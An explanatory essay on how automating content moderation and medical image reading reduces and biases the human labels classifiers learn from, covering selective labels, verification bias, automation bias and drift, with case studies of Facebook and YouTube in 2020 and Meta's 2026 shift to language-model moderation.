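# Automation and the shrinking supply of human labels in content moderation and medical imaging, and what it implies for military targeting

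## How a classifier trained on human decisions reduces those decisions

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and hospitals use them to find signs of disease in scans. In both fields, the program learns from decisions that people have recorded, called labels. Moderators label posts as violating or not, and radiologists and pathologists label images as showing cancer or not. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output comes close to those labels. Engineers train the program on some of the labels and keep others back to test it.

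Companies and hospitals mostly adopt classifiers to save human work. When the software decides a case alone, no moderator or radiologist records a judgment on it, so the next version of the model has fewer human decisions to learn from, and those come from a narrower range of cases. This matters to armed forces too, because the software that identifies vehicles and buildings in drone footage also learns from images that people have labelled.

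### From human decisions to a model and back

At first, people decide every case that reaches them. A model trained on their decisions then gives each new case a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the case is to be positive (a violation or a cancer). The operator sets thresholds on that score to determine which cases a person sees and which ones the software decides. Engineers train the next model on people's decisions about the cases that still reached them.

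Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described its own version in a public explainer. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate system then acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to human reviewers. A new model often has low confidence, so the reviewers make the final call, and "our technology can learn from each human decision". Meta says the technology becomes more accurate after thousands of such decisions, but gave no figures for how much the reviewers' work decreases as the model's confidence grows.

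Engineers at the company had been more explicit about that two years earlier. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) surveyed the methods that platforms use, noting that they were not describing Facebook's own system. Software may remove a post at once if it scores as violating with very high confidence, they write, while trained reviewers get posts that are only potentially violating and posts that users report. They list "auto-deletion volume" as a measure of success because it helps to reduce the workload of human labelling. The operator therefore wants fewer human labels, at least while the reduction appears to save work.

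Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 of 100,000 cases are truly positive. People used to read all of them. Now a model sends people only the 5,000 cases that score above a threshold, which include 900 of the positives, and the reviewers label all 5,000 correctly. The number of human labels has fallen by 95%. The model's sensitivity, the share of true positives that it catches, is 90%. Of the cases people review, 18% are positive, compared with 1% of all cases. The other 100 positives are among the 95,000 cases that nobody reads, about one in 950.

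Most managers would take that trade. People do a twentieth of the reading and still find nine positives in ten.

### What happens to the labels

The cycle reduces the number of human labels, leaves the model to select which cases people label, and may show people the model's answer before they give their own. These problems call for different remedies.

The drop in the number of labels is probably the least serious problem. Of the 95,000 labels lost in the example, 94,900 were negatives, and a model can learn what an ordinary post looks like from far fewer than that. If the operator had kept 5,000 labels by drawing cases at random, only about 50 would have been positive. The model's queue is therefore a much better training set for recognising the kinds of violation the model already detects. The shortage matters more for rare categories. Halevy and colleagues point out that hate speech and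 nudity are relatively frequent while child abuse and trafficking are relatively rare, so the amount of training data varies widely between kinds of violation.

However, about five of the 50 positives in the random 5,000 would be cases that the model scored too low to send to the queue, and reviewers would find them. Additional labels from the queue would not include any such cases, because the model's scores determine what enters it.

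### Selective labels and verification bias

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone who tests an algorithm on the known outcomes is therefore testing it on people whom judges thought safe to release, rather than on a random sample of defendants.

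Only one of a classifier's two kinds of error can be checked this way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant the model would have refused, repayment records showed which of them was right. When the officer had refused an applicant the model would have approved, there was no loan to check. Similarly, content reviewers discover a model's false alarms when they open flagged posts and clear them, but the posts it misses stay up without review.

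Missing labels are easier to recover in content moderation than in bail decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that never come into existence. A defendant who stays in jail has no record of returning to court or failing to return, and nobody can create one afterwards. An unread post already either violates the rules or doesn't, so the operator of a moderation system can get the missing label by having a reviewer read the post. Missing labels are harder to get in medicine. A hospital can send a scan back to a radiologist, but few doctors would order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal.

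Medical statisticians had long known the problem of selective labels as verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard treatment of it in 1983. The bias arises when doctors perform the most reliable available test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients who have already tested positive on another test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 patients who have a scan. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. It is normal in the other 400, of whom only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

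The method of Begg and Greenes scales each group's biopsy results up to the whole group:

corrected sensitivity = (n₁ × p₁) ÷ (n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of biopsied patients in each group who have cancer. Two thirds of 100 is about 67, and one eighth of 400 is 50, so the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a corrected sensitivity of 57%.

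This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. It also depends very heavily on a few patients. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the corrected figure would have been 87% if those 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. In the 100,000-case example, the correction can't be made at all, because people read no case below the threshold and so there is no p₂.

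*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased when the test result alone decides which cases get verified. The 18% in the example is a predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, so it is correct. But an operator who watches only that number cannot tell how many positives the model misses.

Besides hiding errors, selection can teach a model something false. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on emergency department electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would then get a stent or bypass surgery. They did well among catheterised patients, with an AUC between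 0.740 and 0.770. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers compared the models' scores with major cardiac events and deaths over the following 30 days. The AUC in this group was between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

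Their explanation is that a patient with a normal-looking ECG gets catheterised only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, normal-looking ECGs therefore occur with real disease unusually often, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal result as a warning sign. This link disappears outside the tested group. In the researchers' simulations, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some of the disease could not be detected from the ECG. Models they trained on types of heart attack that leave clearer traces on the ECG kept an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients.

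The study measured this failure on real patients, but it used cardiac events as a proxy outcome for untested patients, and those events have causes other than a missed diagnosis. Doctors, rather than a model, chose whom to test, so the study is evidence about selective labels and does not show a model degrading through its own routing. A similar failure could plausibly happen in moderation, though this is an inference from the mechanism. Users who report a post often know things that its text does not contain, such as a history between two people, so a model trained on reported posts could learn to associate harmless wording with abuse.

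*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses the full loop mathematically, with the model itself determining which cases get labels. The operator deploys a model, the model scores new cases from the population, and the operator sees labels only for cases that reach the threshold, then retrains on those cases. The paper proves that a single round of this can produce a model as far from the correct one as the range of permitted models allows, even if the population never changes. The proof uses a simplified example with two kinds of case, both always positive. The deployed model admits only the rarer kind, which makes up a tenth of the total. Retraining on those cases alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, raising its scores for the kind it already admits and lowering them for the other nine tenths.

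A construction like that shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Simulations of retraining on hospital records are closer to practice. Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a remedy, in which the operator sets lower and upper limits on the probability that an unseen case is positive and trains against the worst case within those limits. In their lending experiments, this worked almost as well as having every label. Narrower limits give a better guarantee, but an operator who has never looked at cases below the threshold has little basis for setting them.

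### Labels given with the model's answer in view

Even the cases that people still read may yield a different kind of label. A reviewer who sees the model's suggestion first produces an assisted label, and people tend to follow a machine's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a language model's suggestions change the labels people produce. They had 410 crowdworkers tag quotations from community discussions with themes from a fixed list. Some worked unaided and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. A tag counted if three of five workers chose it. The overlap between the workers' tags and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and 81 to 87% with them, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions. One theme, about basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 appearances without suggestions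 to 19 with them.

The shift's effect on testing is worse than the shift itself. When the researchers graded GPT-4's tags against the labels of unaided workers, the average F1 score was 0.47 (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are right, and 1 is perfect). When they graded the same tags against the labels of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, the score was 0.79. The score rose because the suggestions had influenced the labels used for grading, not because the model had improved. The suggestions also did not save the workers time in this setting.

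The participants were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues say that domain experts might anchor less. A radiologist looking for a tumour has more objective evidence to go on than someone deciding whether a remark is about "trust". But identifying hate speech or harassment is more like the crowdworkers' task than the radiologist's.

Influence is also the easiest of the three effects to prevent. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of multilingual text annotation, had annotators record a first judgment before seeing the model's output. The same rule would help in a review queue, but only partly, because reviewers there know that software or a person has already found every case suspicious. Even if they haven't seen the score, their judgments aren't independent labels, because the model picked the cases. An independent label requires both that the person has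 not seen the model's output and that the model did not choose the case.

### Kinds of drift

Labels also change for reasons unrelated to routing. In label drift, people come to label the same kind of case differently over time. Meta says that its policies change with its products, social norms and language. Halevy and colleagues give the example of reviewers who received new guidance to apply a rule against content leading to imminent physical harm to bogus COVID-19 treatments. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) argues that an automated system judges future speech by what its labellers found acceptable in the past, so a platform whose norms have changed may keep enforcing the old ones.

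In a change of prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive rises or falls while the rules and the kinds of case stay the same. Alternatively, the cases themselves may change, as when a new type of positive appears. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a newly invented fraud, which changes the odds of fraud only in the contexts where it occurs.

The term "label drift" has no consistent meaning across papers. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) uses it for unstable human annotation, the sense used above. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, uses it for a change in class proportions, or prevalence. In medical imaging, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses "label shift" and "prevalence shift" interchangeably. A report that a system shows no label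 drift can therefore mean either that its reviewers are consistent or that violations have not become more common.

The distinction matters because a queue can look the same in either case. Suppose the queue in the example goes from 18% positive to 20%. Reviewers may have started to count 100 borderline posts as violations that they used to clear. Or the familiar violations may have become more common. If the true positives rose from 1,000 to about 1,140 and the model scored as before, the queue would also be about 20% positive. Having reviewers decide a fixed set of old cases again would help to tell these apart. Automatic alarms often cannot, because accuracy and precision depend on the balance of classes and so change with prevalence even if the classifier is unchanged. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that drift detectors which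 monitor such measures can go off for that reason alone.

Both of those changes at least show up in the queue. Suppose instead that 200 of the unread negatives are replaced by 200 positives of a new kind, which the model scores low because its training data contained nothing like them. They might be posts in a new code devised by spammers, or scans on which a disease looks unfamiliar.

| | People read everything | Model deployed | New kind of positive appears |
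|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True positives in the stream | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Positives that people find | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Share of reviewed cases that are positive | 1% | 18% | 18% |
| Positives that nobody reads | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Model's true sensitivity | – | 90% | 75% |

True prevalence has risen by a fifth and the number of missed positives has tripled. The reviewers still read 5,000 cases and find 900 positives, so every figure the operator could compute from their decisions is unchanged. A new model trained on those decisions will have no examples of the new kind of positive. If the engineers also treat every unread case as a negative, which is tempting because it provides training data without further review, the next model will be trained with all 200 labeled as harmless.

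Operators of real systems have other ways of finding out. Users report posts that the software has passed, and patients whose cancer was missed come back with symptoms. These signals arrive late and depend on somebody noticing. The operator could also have people read some of the 95,000 at random, but in a sample of 1,000 they would find on average one positive before the change and three after it, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

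## Facebook and YouTube in 2020, when reviewers were sent home

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic emptied the offices of Facebook (now Meta) and YouTube. Both companies lost much of their capacity for human review and let software make more decisions alone. Platforms usually cut human review where they think their software can manage without it, which makes it hard to tell what the reviewers had been contributing. The loss in 2020 was unrelated to the quality of the classifiers, so it served as a natural experiment, in which an outside event suddenly changes one condition and researchers can compare the results before and after it.

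The software Facebook and YouTube used in 2020 is more than six years old and predates the language models that Meta is using to replace human reviewers in 2026. But both companies published counts every quarter, so there are at least some figures to compare.

### Facebook's removals fell in some categories and rose in others

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, described the change on a press call on 11 August 2020 (transcript in Facebook 2020). The company sent all its content reviewers home in March. Software then ranked posts by how severe they seemed, so that the reviewers who could still work saw the worst ones first. Most reviewers were soon working from home, but Facebook considered posts about suicide, self-injury and child sexual exploitation too graphic to review there, so it began to bring a small number of reviewers back into offices to handle them.

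Rosen (2020) reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that, with fewer reviewers, the company acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, and on fewer posts exploiting children on Instagram. It acted on more hate speech posts. The table compares the April-to-June quarter, the first full quarter after the reviewers went home, with the quarters before and after it. Most of the later figures come from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

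| Posts the company acted on | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,400 | 1 million |
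| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

The fall in the number of suicide and self-injury posts Facebook acted on looks even steeper when measured from the last quarter of 2019, but that quarter was a peak. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook acted on 5 million such posts that quarter. The count fell to 1.7 million in the next quarter and 911,000 in the one after. The data sheet for Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives 2.5 million for the third quarter of 2019.

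Most of the drop also came too early for the missing reviewers to explain it, since they were still at work in January and February. Two months at the late-2019 rate would have produced about 3.3 million actions, nearly twice the 1.7 million Facebook recorded from January to March. Even if the company had acted on nothing in March, the rate must have roughly halved before reviewers went home. The later drop from 1.7 million to 911,000, or 46%, is a better estimate of what changed with the loss of reviewers. On Instagram the equivalent drop was 79%.

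### How one missed decision becomes many

On Facebook's call, a reporter asked why the most extreme material needed human reviewers more than hate speech did. Rosen answered, in part, that reviewers couldn't view that material from home. He also described a feedback loop in which software takes a reviewer's decision that a post breaks the rules and uses it to find similar or identical posts, so one human decision can remove many copies.

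Facebook's reviewers "bank" images of child abuse, meaning that they catalogue them so that software can recognise them later. Without that work, a Facebook spokesperson told the news site Protocol, the software can't find the images at scale, and "this compounds after a while" (quoted in Silicon Republic, 2020).

The loss builds up over several weeks. Suppose reviewers bank 100 new images a week, and users repost each one five times a week for the next ten weeks. At any moment, 1,000 banked images are in circulation, and software removes 5,000 copies of them a week. If reviewers then bank only 20 images a week, the company misses just the 80 images that nobody reviewed in the first week. In the second week, the software also misses 400 copies of unbanked images. It misses 800 in the third week and 4,000 by the eleventh, when it removes only 1,000 copies a week instead of 5,000.

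The loss in this example accumulates until it levels off at 80%, the same as the cut in banking, because old images drop out of circulation. It could compound instead if more users saw and reposted the copies that software missed. That is plausible, but Facebook gave no figures to support it. Recovery would be slow for the same reason as the decline, unless reviewers went back and banked the images they had missed.

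Copy matching therefore depends on new human decisions more directly than a hate speech classifier does, because it cannot recognise an image until somebody has catalogued it. A classifier trained on millions of old posts can score a new one that no person has seen, and will keep working fairly well until the language or the rules change. This difference would help explain why hate speech removals rose while removals of suicide and self-injury posts fell, although Facebook was also improving its hate speech software at the time.

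The published figures don't show how much of the fall came from copy matching. Facebook did not report how many of its removals were copies, and quarterly totals are too coarse to show a decline that builds up over weeks. The totals would have fallen anyway because reviewers were getting through fewer posts. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the child exploitation figures. The count fell by half on Instagram but rose by a tenth on Facebook in the same months, though the same company ran both. Rosen mentioned the fall on Instagram without explaining why Facebook was different. Facebook may already have had a larger bank of images or better detection, but that is a guess.

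### The missing appeals and prevalence figures

A count of removals mixes together several things:

posts removed = (violating posts × share of them caught) + harmless posts removed by mistake

Hate speech removals more than doubled, which could have had several causes. Rosen attributed the rise to automation. Facebook had expanded its use in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian early in the year, and then in English, Spanish and Burmese. The share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95%. A reporter from *Les Echos* asked whether hate speech itself might have increased, since French campaign groups had seen more of it while people were stuck at home. Rosen repeated that automation was the cause. When another reporter asked for the increase in English-language posts alone, he didn't have the figure.

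His explanation may well be right, since better detection would raise the share found before any report. More hate speech alone would not obviously have raised it. But more false alarms could have, because a harmless post that software removes before anyone reports it also counts toward that share.

Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, would have helped settle this. Companies estimate it by having people check a random sample of what users see. Facebook first published a prevalence figure for hate speech for the July to September quarter, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with. The figure was 0.10 to 0.11%, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000.

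Facebook had earlier prevalence figures for violent and graphic content, but Rosen reported in August that the company could not calculate prevalence for this category or for adult nudity because it had put removing harmful content ahead of measuring it. That was a reasonable use of scarce reviewers, but it meant that when removals of violent content fell by 41%, from 25.4 million to 15.1 million, nobody outside the company could tell whether users had posted less of it or Facebook had missed more.

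For suicide and self-injury, the company estimates in its data sheet that violating posts made up less than 0.05% of views. This figure is only an upper limit, so exposure could have quadrupled, from 0.01% to 0.04% of views, without making it false.

Facebook also curtailed appeals, in which users ask the company to reconsider removing a post. Between April and June it couldn't always offer them. Users could still register disagreement, and Rosen said that staff looked at these complaints in aggregate and restored posts where appropriate. Gizmodo noted that appeals fell close to zero in every category.

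Facebook nevertheless restored, without an appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate. The terrorism figure equals about 6% of the 8.7 million posts the company acted on under that rule in the quarter, though some of the restored posts may have been removed earlier. With hardly any appeals, Facebook had fewer ways to find its other wrongful removals, and it lost human decisions that it could have used to correct its classifiers.

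### YouTube chose to remove too much

YouTube's software normally flags videos, and people then decide whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that when the company lost reviewers, it chose to let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some of them would be harmless. The alternative was to limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violating videos up.

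The company removed videos most aggressively in the areas of violent extremism and child safety, where it openly accepted lower accuracy. Removals of videos that its systems suspected of breaking these rules more than tripled. Some of those videos showed dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children.

According to the same post, reviewers in a normal quarter clear millions of videos that software has flagged but that break no rules. Each clearance keeps a video up and gives engineers a labelled example of a harmless video that the model wrongly flagged. Such examples are especially useful for training a model to distinguish harmless videos from violations. When software removes a video without waiting for review, nobody records that it was harmless unless the uploader appeals.

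YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, which it said was more than double the number in the previous quarter. Press reports disagree about the earlier figure. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million. The Tubefilter figure is better sourced because it is attributed to YouTube's enforcement report, but it doesn't fit YouTube's claim, since 11.4 million is only 1.9 times 6.1 million.

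Both baselines are unusually low, which matters more than the choice between them. WARC (2020), a marketing research company, described 6.1 million as about two million below normal. YouTube (2020) had reported more than 8.7 million removals for July to September 2019, and against that baseline, removals rose by about 30%. By TheWrap's figures, removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in a single quarter, a much larger increase than a low baseline could plausibly explain.

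Unlike Facebook, YouTube kept its appeals open and put extra staff on them. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube reinstated about 161,000 videos, four times as many as in the previous quarter.

The 50% success rate covers only the removals that uploaders appealed. They appealed fewer than 3% of all removals, and people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. This is another case of selective labels, because the uploaders chose which removals were reviewed again. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of everything YouTube removed, so the share of wrongful removals was probably at least about that. If the removals nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have made 5.7 million mistakes, which is surely too high. YouTube could have narrowed this range by having people review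 a random sample of the removed videos, but its post gives no figure from such a review.

The change in the success rate is more informative than its level. Uploaders appealed about the same proportion of removals in both quarters, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of the removals were mistakes, as YouTube had expected. However, YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an account) for videos that no person had reviewed, so some uploaders had less reason to appeal. The quarters also overlap slightly, because uploaders have 30 days to appeal and a reinstatement may concern a video from the quarter before, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

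People complain about wrongful removals like YouTube's. An uploader whose video is removed gets a notice and can object, but when Facebook failed to remove a post encouraging self-injury, the person who posted it had no reason to object. The published record of 2020 therefore covers wrongful removals better than missed violations.

### Other things that changed in the same months

The natural experiment is imperfect because more than the number of reviewers changed. YouTube deliberately chose to remove a broader range of content, and Facebook was extending automation to new languages, which it had begun doing before the pandemic. A rise in removals may reflect those decisions rather than the smaller number of reviewers.

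Users and content also changed as people spent more time at home and online. Between April and June, Facebook removed more than 7 million pieces of harmful misinformation about COVID-19, a subject that had not existed a year earlier. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children recorded 106% more suspected cases of online child exploitation in March 2020 than in March 2019, according to Silicon Republic. That figure covers many companies and only one month, but it makes it less likely that Instagram acted on half as many posts because users were posting less of this material. Instagram more likely missed violations, although nobody measured this directly.

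Even the size of the staffing loss is unknown. When a reporter from the news agency AFP asked on the call whether human review had fallen by a half or a third, Rosen said he had no exact numbers. He said most reviewers were back online, but that their effectiveness and the kinds of content they could handle at home also mattered. Without knowing how much review the company lost, nobody can work out how many missed violations to expect from a given cut.

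The period was also too short to test the slower problem, in which a new model learns from fewer, more selectively chosen labels. Testing this would require at least one round of retraining and a comparison with a model trained on normal data, and neither company published such a comparison. The 2020 figures show that some removals depended on a continuing supply of human decisions, and that YouTube's removals became less accurate when fewer people checked them. They don't measure whether the companies' classifiers got worse at learning.

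### What happened when reviewers returned

The counts recovered when people came back, as expected if the missing reviewers had caused the falls. On Instagram, actions on suicide and self-injury content and on child exploitation content had returned to their January to March levels by the July to September quarter. On Facebook, actions on suicide and self-injury content rose more slowly, to 1.3 million. Facebook moved some moderation teams back into offices in early October. According to the news report *Facebook transparency report q4 2020 harassment hate takedowns*, the company credited increased moderation for the next rise, to 2.5 million on Facebook and 3.4 million on Instagram in the last quarter of the year.

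The timing fits the explanation only loosely. Instagram's figures recovered while Facebook still described its review capacity as reduced, probably in part because the company had assigned its available reviewers to the most sensitive posts. Instagram's 3.4 million is also far above its level before the reviewers left, so their return can't fully explain the increase. Hate speech removals stayed at about 22 million, as one would expect if they had risen because of better software rather than the temporary shortage of reviewers.

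YouTube started to bring reviewers back in September, a decision that Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, discussed with the *Financial Times* (Tubefilter, *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*, 2020). An extract from that interview in Nieman Lab (2020) describes the software as an overzealous censor and says that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules.

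Facebook never fully restored human review of the posts that users report. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that three years later the company was still telling some users it had too many reports to look at theirs. Its software classified reports as low-risk using criteria such as how serious the threat seemed and how many people were likely to see the post. The reporter had flagged anti-transgender comments on their own post, and Facebook had cleared some, said it would not review others, and removed none. After the reporter contacted the company's press office, Facebook took down all but three, including at least one it had earlier declined to review. Meta would not say how many reports it leaves unread.

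## Meta's replacement of human review with language models in 2026

Facebook suddenly lost its reviewers in 2020 and gradually brought them back. Meta is deliberately cutting human review in 2026 because it says newer software, called large language models (LLMs), does much of the work better. An LLM is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then follow written instructions, including a platform's rules.

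Meta had been moving in this direction for about a year. OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) quotes a May 2025 company report that describes LLMs "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta was also using them to remove posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published that December, Meta said it would switch to the new models over the next few years and need less human review wherever the work was easy to automate.

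### March to November 2026

Meta announced on 19 March 2026 that it would reduce its "reliance on third-party vendors for content enforcement", in a statement quoted in RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*. These vendors employ moderators, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta uses thousands of contract moderators around the world and did not say how many it would cut.

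In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the new technology had consistently done better than its existing systems in all of its tests. People would still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the most serious decisions, such as final rulings on users' appeals against disabled accounts.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes a June *Financial Times* report that LLMs had already replaced about half of all human review requests and would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said Meta wanted the savings, worth billions of dollars, to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast and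 that the company had too few measures of how well the models performed, which Meta also disputed.

The company was shrinking its own workforce in the same months. Katie Paul of Reuters reported from internal documents that Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May and called off planning for a second round in November. The 10% figure covers the whole company, not its moderation teams specifically.

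On 25 November, the *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees who described moderation as "a mess". *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their account. They say the new systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users then find it harder than before to reach a person who can correct the mistake. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while the Argentine news site Infobae says that some shrank to a half or a third. The two reports agree only that some teams lost half their staff.

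The employees spoke anonymously, and they have a reason to be critical because their teams are shrinking. They are also among the few people who can see the errors. But interviews cannot show how common the errors are or whether the older system made fewer.

### Half of which decisions?

News summaries of the *Financial Times* report differ on when Meta replaced that half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says it happened in 2025. Omni's Swedish summary, *Meta hårdsatsar på att låta AI sköta moderering*, says "so far this year". 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), also says this year and attributes the figure to people familiar with the matter.

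Meta's switch from human review to language models almost certainly dates from 2026. Two summaries in different languages give that year, and in December 2025 Meta was still describing the switch as a plan for the coming years. Some replacement began in 2025, when the company started screening harmless posts out of the review queue, which may explain the confusion about the date.

The figure refers to requests for human review. It doesn't mean that half of the reviewers have gone, or that LLMs make half of all moderation decisions, since older software already made many of those without a person. Requests are still the right measure for the supply of labels, because each one used to end with a person recording a decision. Where Meta once collected 100 human labels, it would now collect about 50 on average, and fewer than 10 for the types of content it most wants to automate.

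Meta says it is automating the easy areas and keeping people for the sensitive and difficult ones, so the remaining human labels will also be less typical of posts overall.

### The claims of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations

Meta's main evidence comes from its own tests. In the statement that Dupré reprints, the company says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. According to Infobae, nobody has verified the results independently, and published accounts don't explain how Meta carried out the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

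Both figures are relative, so the absolute improvement depends on how well the human reviewers did. If reviewers decide 20 of every 100 posts wrongly, 13% fewer mistakes would reduce that to about 17, and if they decide 2 wrongly, to about 1.7. Finding 10% more violations could mean catching 55% of them instead of 50%, or 99% instead of 90%.

A model can also make fewer mistakes overall while making more in some languages. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes in the test, 900 in major languages and 100 in smaller ones. A model that made 20% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 50% more in the smaller ones would make 720 + 150 = 870 mistakes, or 13% fewer overall. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be accurate.

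It is also unclear which model the figures come from. The Decoder, summarizing the June report, attributed the same two figures to tests since March. It also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta still gave 13% and 10% as the results of its "latest tests". The two models may have performed equally well, or Meta may have been repeating its earlier results.

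Meta had published more specific results in March. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details. No review team had caught any of these attempts. Another system detected more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A third reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%.

The login scams support Meta's case, because a model can check far more content than people can and so may find violations that would never have reached a human reviewer. The evidence would be stronger if Meta had said who confirmed that the 5,000 attempts were scams. The fall in impersonation reports is harder to interpret, because users report less both when there are fewer impersonators and when the impersonators are more convincing.

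### Who sets the standard when reviewers leave

Meta needs a set of right answers to count a model's mistakes. It says it compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before the model makes real enforcement decisions. If those reviewers supply the right answers, "fewer mistakes than humans" probably means that the model agrees with them more often than ordinary reviewers do. Meta hasn't said whether it calculated the 13% this way. But it must have used some outside standard, because nobody can show that a model makes fewer mistakes than a group of people if that group's own decisions count as the right answers.

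Experienced reviewers presumably learned by judging thousands of ordinary posts, the work Meta is now automating. This needn't cause trouble soon, because the company says it plans to strengthen its specialised in-house team, and testing a model takes far fewer decisions than running a review queue. Thirty experts who each labelled 100 posts a day could produce about 60,000 new labels a month. The difficulty would develop over years, as experts leave, language changes and fewer people have had the practice needed to replace them. This is an inference from how people learn the job, and nobody has measured it at Meta.

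It could come sooner in languages that few reviewers read. Meta says its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its previous systems covered around 80 languages. Meta probably has few experienced reviewers in the added languages to compare a model with. Its requirement that a new system beat the existing one is also easy to meet where the existing one does almost nothing. Even a mediocre model might make people who use those languages safer, but Meta would have little idea how many mistakes the model was making.

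The requirement also gets weaker each time Meta applies it. Once an LLM has replaced the reviewers in some area, it becomes the existing system, and the next model only has to outperform that LLM. Meta could then compare new models with people only if it kept paying experts to label new posts without seeing a model's answer.

### Why a language model may need fewer labels

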